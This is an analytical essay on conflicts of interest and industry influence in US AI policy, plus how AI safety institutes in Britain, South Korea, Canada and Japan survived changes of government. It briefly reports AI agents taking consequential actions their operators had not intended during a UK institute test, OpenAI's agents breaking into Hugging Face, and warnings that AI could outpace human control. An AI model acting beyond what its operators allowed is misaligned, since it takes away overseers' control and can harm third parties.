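Government offices can borrow staff from universities and non-profits, which may keep paying them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, quotes an academic who said that some government roles have no funding unless a third party provides it.

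Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has been one such funder. Politico reported in 2022 that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in Biden's White House science office, and that the office's own lawyer had raised ethical concerns. Schmidt Futures replied that the office was chronically underfunded and that other organisations were helping too. Schmidt was investing in AI companies, so he had an interest in the office's work, but there is no known case of the two employees changing an AI decision in his favour.

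Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Critics told Politico in 2023 that the fellows were steering Congress towards a focus on catastrophic risks and towards licensing rules that would suit the largest developers. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

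Open Philanthropy also gave large grants to RAND, a research organisation whose staff helped with the reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Politico. RAND has defended the independence of its research.

A fellow gains nothing when Anthropic's shares rise, so a funder probably influences policy mostly through whom it selects. By choosing which skills and interests to support, it can change who advises officials without asking for anything in return.

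AI companies including Google and Microsoft have also funded congressional staff, according to a 2023 article cited by Wei and colleagues. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because experts recognise bad ideas, or because they share their funders' assumptions.

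### Company leaders on advisory councils

In April 2024 Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, set up a board to advise on AI in power grids, airports and other essential services. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, researchers and elected officials held most of the other seats. Mayorkas said the members were not there to develop their businesses. Trump's officials dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

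The science council that Trump appointed in March 2026 has a larger share of business leaders. The White House named 13 initial members, including Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At least nine of the 13 are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis.

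- Biden's homeland security board: 13 ÷ 22 = 59% company leaders
- Trump's science council: 12 ÷ 13 = 92% business leaders

Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, sat on both. Biden's science council, which had 30 members, is a fairer comparison. Mervis (2026) reports in *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* that two-thirds of them belonged to the National Academies, the country's main scientific honour societies. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) called the new membership "a striking departure" from earlier councils but noted that Trump could appoint up to 24 people and planned to add more.

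The Revolving Door Project describes the 12 as executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI companies or projects. That clearly describes Huang and Zuckerberg, but it fits Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard less closely, since they run nuclear and fusion companies and are connected to AI mainly because data centres need electricity.

Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks, according to ABC News. Several members will therefore assess the dangers of products their own companies sell. The White House defends the choice of members by calling them the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology". The council can only advise. The law on advisory committees requires a fair balance of viewpoints, but courts have often been reluctant to enforce that.

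### Moves between government and companies

Two of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force had careers in technology. Emil Michael was Uber's chief business officer until 2017. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, before he joined the government in 2025. The one-year rule on past employers has probably run out for both. The other two leaders, Jay Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, are lawyers.

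Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described Clayton and Ferguson as the Force's heads, but ANI listed all four men as its leaders. If Ruberry is right, the other two men's careers would matter less. Trump said the Force would "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans".

Officials of both parties have taken jobs at AI companies. Michael Kratsios left Trump's first administration for Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and returned to government as Trump's science adviser in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the testing centre's first director, joined Anthropic that year. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council.

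Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Amodei rejected the charge and listed ways the company had worked with the administration. There is no public evidence that Kelly or Chhabra favoured Anthropic while in office, and the centre Kelly led announced testing agreements with Anthropic and its main competitor on the same day.

In Congress, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. An expert pointed out to Wei and colleagues that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum in 2023. The extra seat suggests that Microsoft had better access, but it isn't evidence that policy changed.

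### Donations and the Emirates chip deal

Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's inauguration, and Apple's chief executive personally gave the same amount. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, wrongly describes these as donations from the four companies to Trump's campaign. Because the money went to the inauguration, it could not have helped him win. Amazon and Google had also given to Biden's inauguration, though less. The Brennan Center says some AI developers made sizeable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

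The most serious allegation about family business concerns the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal that let the country buy 500,000 AI chips. The Revolving Door Project points out that, a few weeks earlier, the man who controls the Emirates' sovereign wealth fund had deposited $2 billion with World Liberty Financial. Trump's family partly owns this cryptocurrency company, and a son of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, helped found it.

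"Deposited" is a loose description. An Emirati investment firm used $2 billion of World Liberty's stablecoin to pay for a stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty can earn interest on the dollars that back the coins for as long as people hold them. At an interest rate of 4%, that would come to:

$2 billion × 4% = $80 million a year

The White House and World Liberty have denied any connection with the chip deal, and the White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Section 208 covers neither Trump nor his adult children's interests. The timing is suspicious but does not by itself prove a connection. Biden's administration had also approved some exports of advanced chips to the Emirates, and Trump's officials preferred deals with individual countries anyway.

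### Do ties change decisions?

It is hard to tell from individual cases whether a tie to industry changed policy, because nobody knows what the official would have done without it. Researchers have had more success studying jobs in which many people make similar decisions.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator immediately fell by 24% and did not recover, even though they had lost a powerful connection and none of their skills. To rule out other causes, the study compared these lobbyists with others whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, were still in Congress.

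An earlier version of the paper by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated that a typical lobbyist lost about $182,000 a year in revenue after the senator they had worked for left office, based on 88 such lobbyists between 1998 and 2008. The figure counts the full value of each contract even if several lobbyists worked on it, so it does not measure the drop in a lobbyist's own pay. The average effect for former aides to House members was too small to distinguish from chance.

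Clients evidently pay for connections, but the study doesn't measure whether those connections changed any laws. It does suggest that turnover makes a company's political ties lose value quickly, so the company has a reason to look for new ones. In 2026 Anthropic, which had hired Biden officials, appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) comes closer to measuring decisions. It linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office distributes applications within each speciality more or less at random, so examiners could not simply have picked the strongest ones.

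The examiners were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, which suggests that examiners were trying to please potential employers. The patents they granted to their future employers also seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

Evidence of capture is weaker in finance. Tabakovic and Wollmann review earlier studies that compared bank examiners across states or over time and tended to find no sign of it. Law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, hire its harsher prosecutors. Credit rating analysts, who work for private agencies, did give higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

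The number of moves between government and industry is weak evidence of whether they change policy. According to Chicago Booth, former SEC staff filed 789 notices in five years that they intended to represent clients before the agency, but there was no proof of an exchange of favours. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) finds that researchers judge the revolving door differently depending on the agency.

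Patent examiners are an imperfect model for AI officials. They are mostly junior and decide many similar cases with little supervision, while a White House adviser makes a few unusual decisions that journalists and rivals watch. That scrutiny might discourage favouritism, but a biased decision by an adviser would also matter far more than one bad patent.

### Has industry captured AI policy?

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked 17 sets of experts about industry's influence on US AI policy. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured the policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

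The experts interviewed mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which is what many people in AI mean by regulatory capture. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies persuade officials that any regulation would help China win. Thirteen named direct lobbying. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers, and some experts thought it would become important only after the government had binding rules to enforce.

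These opinions predate Trump's second term. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose donors paid for the study, so the study also had an outside funder by the standard applied to government staff.

In a more alarming account published in 2026, Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Ten were revolving-door cases, six of them in the United States. But the researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the revolving door appeared in 24% of those, compared with 5% of the 75 that came from a systematic search. The categories are also open to interpretation, since the two people who read each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussing their choices. The study is a useful catalogue of capture methods,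 but Birhane and colleagues make clear that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

Groups other than AI companies could also sway a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulatory capture can happen without corruption, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have economic reasons to influence AI rules.

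### Does the government need the companies' people?

The main argument for allowing these ties is that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies have the models, the computers and the money to pay researchers, so a government that excluded their people would know less about what it was trying to regulate. An advocacy group executive told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders in AI policy are both independent of the industry and uninterested in working there after leaving government.

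The companies that advise officials also gain from what those officials come to believe. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The advice can still be good. A former congressional staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime, and who gave Congress both useful information and points that suited the company.

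There are several ways to get the expertise with less of the conflict:

- **Selling shares** removes the most direct incentive and costs the government no knowledge. It does nothing about friendships or hopes of a future job, and a serving chief executive like Huang can hardly do it.
- **Narrow recusal** suits technical staff. A former Anthropic engineer at the testing centre could stay out of tests of Anthropic's models and still test those of the other four companies with announced agreements. It doesn't work for someone who advises on the whole industry.
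- **Better pay** would make it easier to stay in government. Patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while those with law degrees can start at up to $160,000 in private practice. Congress could close a gap of that size, but leading AI researchers can earn many times a federal salary.
- **In-house testing** lets officials check what companies tell them. One expert told Axios that the labs raise alarms for good reasons but also have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

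Longer bans on joining industry are another option, but Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone do not justify them. Bans could discourage talented people from working in government, and the prospect of a good job later may make examiners work harder.

In-house testing seems the most promising, because it reduces the need to trust anyone's advice. In June 2026 the testing centre could examine Anthropic's new safeguards itself instead of relying on the company's description. But testers can only examine models they know about. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government learned of it, according to a comment by Dave Kasten in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

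The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, also wants the government to have its own testing capacity, run by "impartial experts". Such experts may be hard to find, because many specialists who have never worked for an AI company have received money from philanthropies with strong views on AI.

The need for expertise is a good reason to hire former company engineers and listen to company heads, but a much weaker reason to give business leaders 12 of 13 seats on a council that has to report on AI's risks. Business leaders can share what they know by answering questions and making their companies' models available for testing, as several companies already do.

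### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign of influence would be a decision that went against the advice of career staff and benefited something an adviser owned. Either one alone is weak evidence, because leaders overrule their staff for many honest reasons and a good policy can happen to make an adviser richer. The table applies this test to decisions under both presidents, counting a funder's or relative's interests as well as an adviser's own.

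| Decision | Against staff advice? | Good for related financial interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in Biden's order, 2023 | No sign of it | Unclear: they burdened Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested, but also its competitors |
| Emirates chip deal, 2025 | Staff advice not public | World Liberty gained from the Emirati payment, but there is no proof of a link |
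| Fast approval of H200 exports, 2026 | Reportedly, over other agencies' objections | No known holding by Jeffrey Kessler, who sped them up |
| Shorter review of new models, June 2026 | Some people in the talks wanted mandatory testing; staff advice not public | Possibly, though Sacks had sold his main AI stakes |
| Limits on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Staff advice not public | No: they made some Nvidia sales harder, eight months after Huang joined the science council |

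None of these decisions clearly meets both conditions. It also matters which part of a decision one looks at. In the June order, for example, Sacks helped shorten the review, but Transformer quoted Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, calling the order as a whole "a significant loss" for Sacks's side.

Staff advice is usually confidential, so the missing evidence doesn't clear anyone. The H200 approvals may be the easiest case to investigate. A House committee already has some of the licensing records. Other departments also review export applications, so the committee could request their written objections and the financial disclosures of everyone who overruled them.

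## Changes of government in Britain, South Korea, Canada and Japan

Britain, South Korea, Canada and Japan each set up an AI safety institute between November 2023 and November 2024, and each has changed leaders since. None is known to have closed its institute. South Korea and Japan passed AI laws, Canada's bill lapsed, and Britain's government has not introduced the bill it promised in 2024.

### How these systems differ from the American one

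In Britain, Canada and Japan, the prime minister depends on the support of the legislature, and career officials run the departments under a small number of ministers. A new British government brings in its own ministers and about a hundred special advisers, while nearly everyone below them stays. South Korea's system is closer to that of the United States, because voters elect a president who appoints ministers, vice-ministers and a large personal staff.

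British and Canadian prime ministers can create, merge or abolish departments on their own authority and settle the legal details later. In Japan and South Korea, the legislature must pass a law to change the list of ministries.

A bill that hasn't passed usually dies when a parliament ends. In Britain and Canada it can also die when the government ends a session early (prorogation), unless members agree to carry it over or revive it. A Canadian prime minister in political trouble can end a session at short notice. American bills also lapse at the end of a Congress, but the dates of a Congress are fixed, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027.

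### Do new ministers close British agencies?

In *The politics of agency death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) studied British executive agencies, which deliver services such as issuing passports under a minister's direction, from 1989 to 2012. They found that missing its targets did not make an agency more likely to close. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to be closed.

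In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) studied 723 British bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, such as regulators and expert committees. Between 1985 and 2008, 420 of them ended. A body was no more likely to end when the government in power was ideologically far from the one that had created it. This surprised the researchers, because a British government with a majority faces fewer obstacles to closing agencies than an American president does.

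The two findings are compatible. The studies cover different kinds of agencies, and a minister may want to undo a predecessor's work even when both belong to the same party. A change of minister could therefore put an agency at risk even if a change of party adds little further risk.

British bodies also seem to end more often than American ones. Dividing the number of endings by the yearly entries in each dataset gives a rough annual rate, using Lewis's figures for the United States:

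Britain: 420 ÷ 5,713 = 7.4%

United States: 251 ÷ 6,550 = 3.8%

Part of the gap comes from definitions. Greasley and Hanretty included mergers and reorganisations, many of which would not meet Lewis's stricter test. They argue that even a new name can erase the reputation an agency has built.

They suggest several reasons why a change of party made no difference. For example, parties may hold back from closing each other's agencies for fear of retaliation. Agencies may also follow a new government's wishes closely enough to make closing them pointless, which fits the recent history of the UK institute fairly well.

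The institute is too new to be included in either study and might not have qualified anyway. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025 as a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A government can rename or move a division more easily than it can close a body with its own board.

### The UK institute under three prime ministers

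Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the announcement reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

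A DSIT press release (2025) called the change a "reset", but on the same day Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. In TechRadar's view, "safety" had covered more than "security", including misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society.

Kyle was closer to the truth, because the institute went on testing models for the same main dangers, although it gained a team on criminal misuse and was ordered not to concentrate on bias or free speech. It also continued some work on social questions. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a study by the institute's researchers and others of how well chatbots change people's political views, with nearly 77,000 participants.

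| | Under the Conservatives, to July 2024 | Under Labour, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Test advanced models, study their risks, inform policy | The same, with more emphasis on crime and national security |
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce | £66 million in 2025–26, then a planned £60 million a year |
| Technical staff | About 30 in spring 2024 | More than 100 |
| Publications | First test results, on five unnamed models | Results on named models, reports on trends, an account of its own security incident |
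| Place in government | DSIT | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 |

The budget row needs some explanation. In June 2025 the government announced £240 million for the institute, which sounds like a large increase on the £66 million that DSIT had allocated for 2025–26. But it covers four years, as the department's later spending plans make clear:

£240 million ÷ 4 = £60 million a year

That is 9% less than in 2025–26, before adjusting for inflation, but still far more than the US testing centre gets. A four-year plan also gives managers some confidence when they hire. However, the plan does not guarantee the funding, and the department that published it no longer exists.

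### Burnham abolishes the department and keeps the institute

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister on 20 July 2026. He dismissed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Kendall was the third technology secretary to oversee the AI Security Institute, and none of the three held the job for 18 months.

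The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce there to run the government's AI strategy. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and now attends Cabinet, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

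DSIT, the institute's parent department, survived a change of governing party but was abolished after the governing party changed its leader. This is consistent with what James and colleagues would lead one to expect, although DSIT was a full department rather than an executive agency. Raconteur called Burnham's first steps contradictory because he gave AI its highest position in British government but scrapped the ministry built to deliver it. Laura Gilbert, the former head of a government AI unit, complained that staff affected by the previous reorganisation had finished moving that same week, according to Computer Weekly. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

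Many of the people stayed. Narayan had been a minister at DSIT since September 2025. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser under the Conservatives and then a Labour minister. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, have replaced the institute's interim director. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI. A similar appointment in the US, with Trump choosing Biden's AI adviser to run the testing centre, seems unlikely.

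In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) credit governments of both parties with building this capacity over three years. They write that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

That access depends on the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that by 12 October the institute was evaluating "the latest generation" of models after work with developers and the US government, but it didn't name the models. Even if successive British governments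 protect the institute's budget and staff, they can't make an American company hand over a model.

One of the institute's own tests also went wrong that summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that it was among several cases in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the activity, investigated and published the results, then began tightening its controls. Narayan treated the incident as a reason to improve the institute's security and did not suggest closing the institute.

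### A public warning from the prime minister's own department

Britain's institute does not appear to have become more cautious in public in the first months after its move to the centre of government. Critics of the plan to move the US centre's leaders to the White House fear that it would have this kind of effect.

On 30 November the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that AI systems' abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". They wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said he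 wanted the G20 countries to agree an AI compact when Britain leads the group in 2027, and that the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit that November to act.

The letter is good evidence that the institute can still say alarming things in public. It is weaker evidence that the institute is independent, because Burnham welcomed the warning and used it to support his own plans. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government would be a harder test of that independence.

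### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle intended to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

More than two years later the government has done neither. The delay was a choice, unlike in Canada, where a bill ran out of parliamentary time. Labour had a large majority and could have passed a law whenever it wanted. Ministers seem to have worried about putting off American AI companies and clashing with the Trump administration.

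In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". For now it is considering adding some AI measures to the rules under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses. The bill mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The plans announced so far deal with responding to incidents and would not require a developer to let the institute test a model.

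The missing law also affects how easily the institute could be closed. Greasley and Hanretty estimate that the more formal kinds of arm's-length body were about 46% less likely to end in any given year than advisory committees. The larger bodies may have lasted longer because they were more useful or more expensive to close. Still, a prime minister who wanted to abolish the institute would need more time and more votes if it had a statute.

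### Hogarth, Clifford and Leung

Some of the founders of Britain's AI policy were investors, and the government has handled their interests case by case. Advisers must declare their interests and then agree terms with officials, but no general rule requires them to sell shares.

Hogarth had invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic, before becoming the taskforce's chair. He reportedly agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the kind of model the taskforce would examine. This was stricter than letting him keep the shares and recuse himself, and it makes sense because his staff were going to test those companies' products. Hogarth remained chair after Labour took office. The AI Security Institute still listed him after August 2025, describing him as "a leading tech investor and entrepreneur".

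Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan and then advised Starmer on AI until July 2025. He worked for governments of both parties, which provided some continuity but also meant that an investor in technology companies was helping two governments decide how to promote the industry.

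The clearest dispute over his interests came more than a year after he left the adviser's job. Clifford was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science and had £184 million to spend in 2025–26. In a letter to Onwurah, the science minister, McDonald (2026), set out what happened next:

- 31 July 2026: Officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic.
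- August: They agree terms that let him stay as ARIA's chair. He will stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and keep ARIA's information from the company.
- 2 September: Clifford's new job becomes public.
- 6 September: He decides to resign from ARIA.
- 6 November: His transition period as chair ends.

Onwurah had objected on 4 September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that holding both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford wrote that he was leaving so that his new role would not distract from ARIA's work, but *The Guardian* reported that senior MPs had pressured him out. Stan points out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that the facts fit both versions.

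For the last two months, officials added stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had also asked whether a conflict could be too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald did not answer that directly in his reply, though he had asked officials to look at strengthening the process.

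The dispute went differently from the one over David Sacks. Onwurah got the dates and terms in writing within two weeks. She belongs to the governing party and chairs a committee, whereas the lawmakers who asked about Sacks's working days were in the minority. But the British rules were no stricter than the American ones. Officials had already approved the arrangement, and it ended only when MPs found out about it.

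In August 2025, Starmer had appointed Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, to replace Clifford as his main adviser on AI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says that she kept her institute post, split her time between the two jobs, and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Leung was an official who helped run tests of the models, while Clifford had come from investing.

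This removed one kind of conflict of interest but left others. Leung worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to TechRound, so she was testing a former employer's products. She was also advising the prime minister on a field in which her institute competed for money and influence. Those ties are probably less worrying than a portfolio of start-ups, but an adviser from the institute is not a neutral judge of how much money or influence it should have.

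Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, while also holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham's government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

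### South Korea: a law passed in a crisis

South Korea had the most dramatic change of government of the four. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him 11 days later. On 26 December, while Yoon was suspended from office, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with almost no opposition. An earlier AI bill had lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

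Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election of 3 June 2025 and took office the next day. His party already controlled the Assembly and had voted for the law, so he had little reason to undo it. It took effect under him in January 2026.

South Korea's law covers much more than security. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and systems used in fields such as health care and hiring carry extra duties. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks and report to the government on how they have done so. The threshold for these models is 10^26 computing operations in training, the same number Biden's order used. South Korea therefore has in statute a reporting duty similar to the one Trump ended by revoking that order.

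The law's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would be trivial for a large company, and Lee's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's effect therefore depends mostly on whether firms want to stay on good terms with the ministry.

Yoon's government opened South Korea's AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state research institute for electronics. The safety institute continued under Lee, and the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis. Lee made larger changes higher in government, turning Yoon's national AI committee into a National AI Strategy Committee that he chairs and, in October 2025, raising the science minister to deputy prime minister.

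Lee also recruited from industry. Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI research at the internet company Naver, became his senior secretary for AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, became science minister. Both companies build large language models and stood to benefit from Lee's plan to fund a Korean model that could compete with foreign ones.

In August 2025 the science ministry chose five groups for the programme, including Naver's and LG's. In January 2026, after the first evaluation, it dropped Naver's group and kept LG's. Naver's elimination is some evidence against simple favouritism, since Ha's former employer lost a contest run by the government he served. LG's success doesn't prove favouritism, because LG may just have had a better model.

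South Korea's rule on shares is much stricter than the American one. Senior officials, together with their spouses and close family, may hold no more than 30 million won in shares connected to their duties. They have about two months to sell anything above that or put it in a blind trust, unless a review committee finds the shares unrelated to their job. A Korean trustee must first sell the original shares, which trustees in most countries can keep, so that the official can't guess what the trust contains.

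Under this rule, Ha and Bae could not have kept large holdings in Naver or LG by getting a waiver from the president's lawyers, as Sacks did from the White House. But the rule can't deal with loyalty to former colleagues or the hope of returning to a company later. It may also discourage some people from serving, because founders of private companies often can't find a buyer for their shares within two months, or would lose control if they sold.

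### Canada: a bill lost and an institute kept

Canada's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have put duties on companies whose AI systems could seriously affect people, with heavy fines for violations. Critics thought it left too much to future regulations, and the government was still rewriting parts of it in committee two years later.

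On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued until March to give the Liberals time to choose another leader. As a side effect, the bill died that day after two and a half years of work, without opponents having to defeat it or a new government having to repeal it.

Mark Carney became prime minister in March and won an election in April. He could have reintroduced the bill but didn't. He appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, a former journalist, who said he would put more weight on the economic benefits of AI and less on regulation. Solomon planned narrower measures, beginning with privacy. The same party had changed its policy under a new leader, though Carney never had to vote against his predecessor's bill.

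The Canadian AI Safety Institute was only eight weeks old when Trudeau announced his resignation. It had C$50 million over five years:

C$50 million ÷ 5 = C$10 million a year

Canada's institute is closer in size to the US testing centre than to the UK institute. Carney's government kept it and still described it as part of its AI policy. The institute does much of its work through research grants and existing government laboratories, so there was less of an organisation to close than in Britain, and closing it would have saved very little.

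Canadian law gives ministers, their staff and their policy advisers, paid or unpaid, 120 days to sell listed shares or put them in a blind trust. Before entering politics, Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investor in data centres and energy. He used a blind trust and agreed to a screen under which his chief of staff and the country's top civil servant keep him away from decisions involving Brookfield and about a hundred other companies.

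Opposition politicians objected that Carney knew what he had put into the trust, which is a fair criticism, particularly of stock options that take years to pay out. The screen also doesn't cover general policy. A decision to support data centres across the country could help Brookfield along with everyone else. American ethics law has a similar problem with general matters.

### Japan: the same party throughout

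Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, inside a government agency that promotes information technology. Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida that October, and Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba a year later. Each became prime minister as leader of the Liberal Democratic Party, although Takaichi changed coalition partners when she took office.

The institute has therefore been through two changes of prime minister, and the AI law, which parliament passed under Ishiba in May 2025, has been through one. The law created a headquarters for AI strategy, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a basic plan. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no fines.

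Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025, which called for strengthening the institute. She had been the minister for science policy and economic security when Kishida set the institute up, so she was continuing a project she already knew. A new leader also faces little pressure to repeal a law with no penalties, since companies have little reason to lobby against it.

Under a 2001 cabinet rule, Japanese ministers must place their shares in a trust and must not trade while in office. The rule is not a statute, so a prime minister could have the cabinet adopt a different one.

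### The four countries and the United States

| Country | Turnover since the institute opened | Institute | AI law | Rule on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New party, January 2025 | Renamed twice, given new tasks, kept | No federal law on frontier models; Biden's order revoked | Sell, stay out of the matter or get a waiver |
| Britain | New party, July 2024; new leader, July 2026 | Renamed, moved to the Cabinet Office, kept | Promised in 2024, not introduced | Advisers declare interests; officials set terms case by case |
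| South Korea | New party, June 2025 | Kept, with a basis in law | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Senior officials sell or use a blind trust that sells |
| Canada | New leader, March 2025 | Kept | Lapsed in January 2025 | Ministers and their advisers sell listed shares or use a blind trust |
| Japan | New leaders, October 2024 and October 2025 | Kept | Passed in May 2025, no penalties | Ministers put shares in a trust under a cabinet rule |

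The most striking column is the one on institutes, because all five survived. But five survivals are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that each institute had a 30% chance of closing after its country changed leaders. The chance that all five would survive anyway is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17%

So the record can't rule out a fairly high risk. The five cases also aren't independent, because the institutes work together and all benefited when models like Mythos made testing look useful to politicians who had shown little interest in it before. None of the five has yet faced a government that badly wanted to close it.

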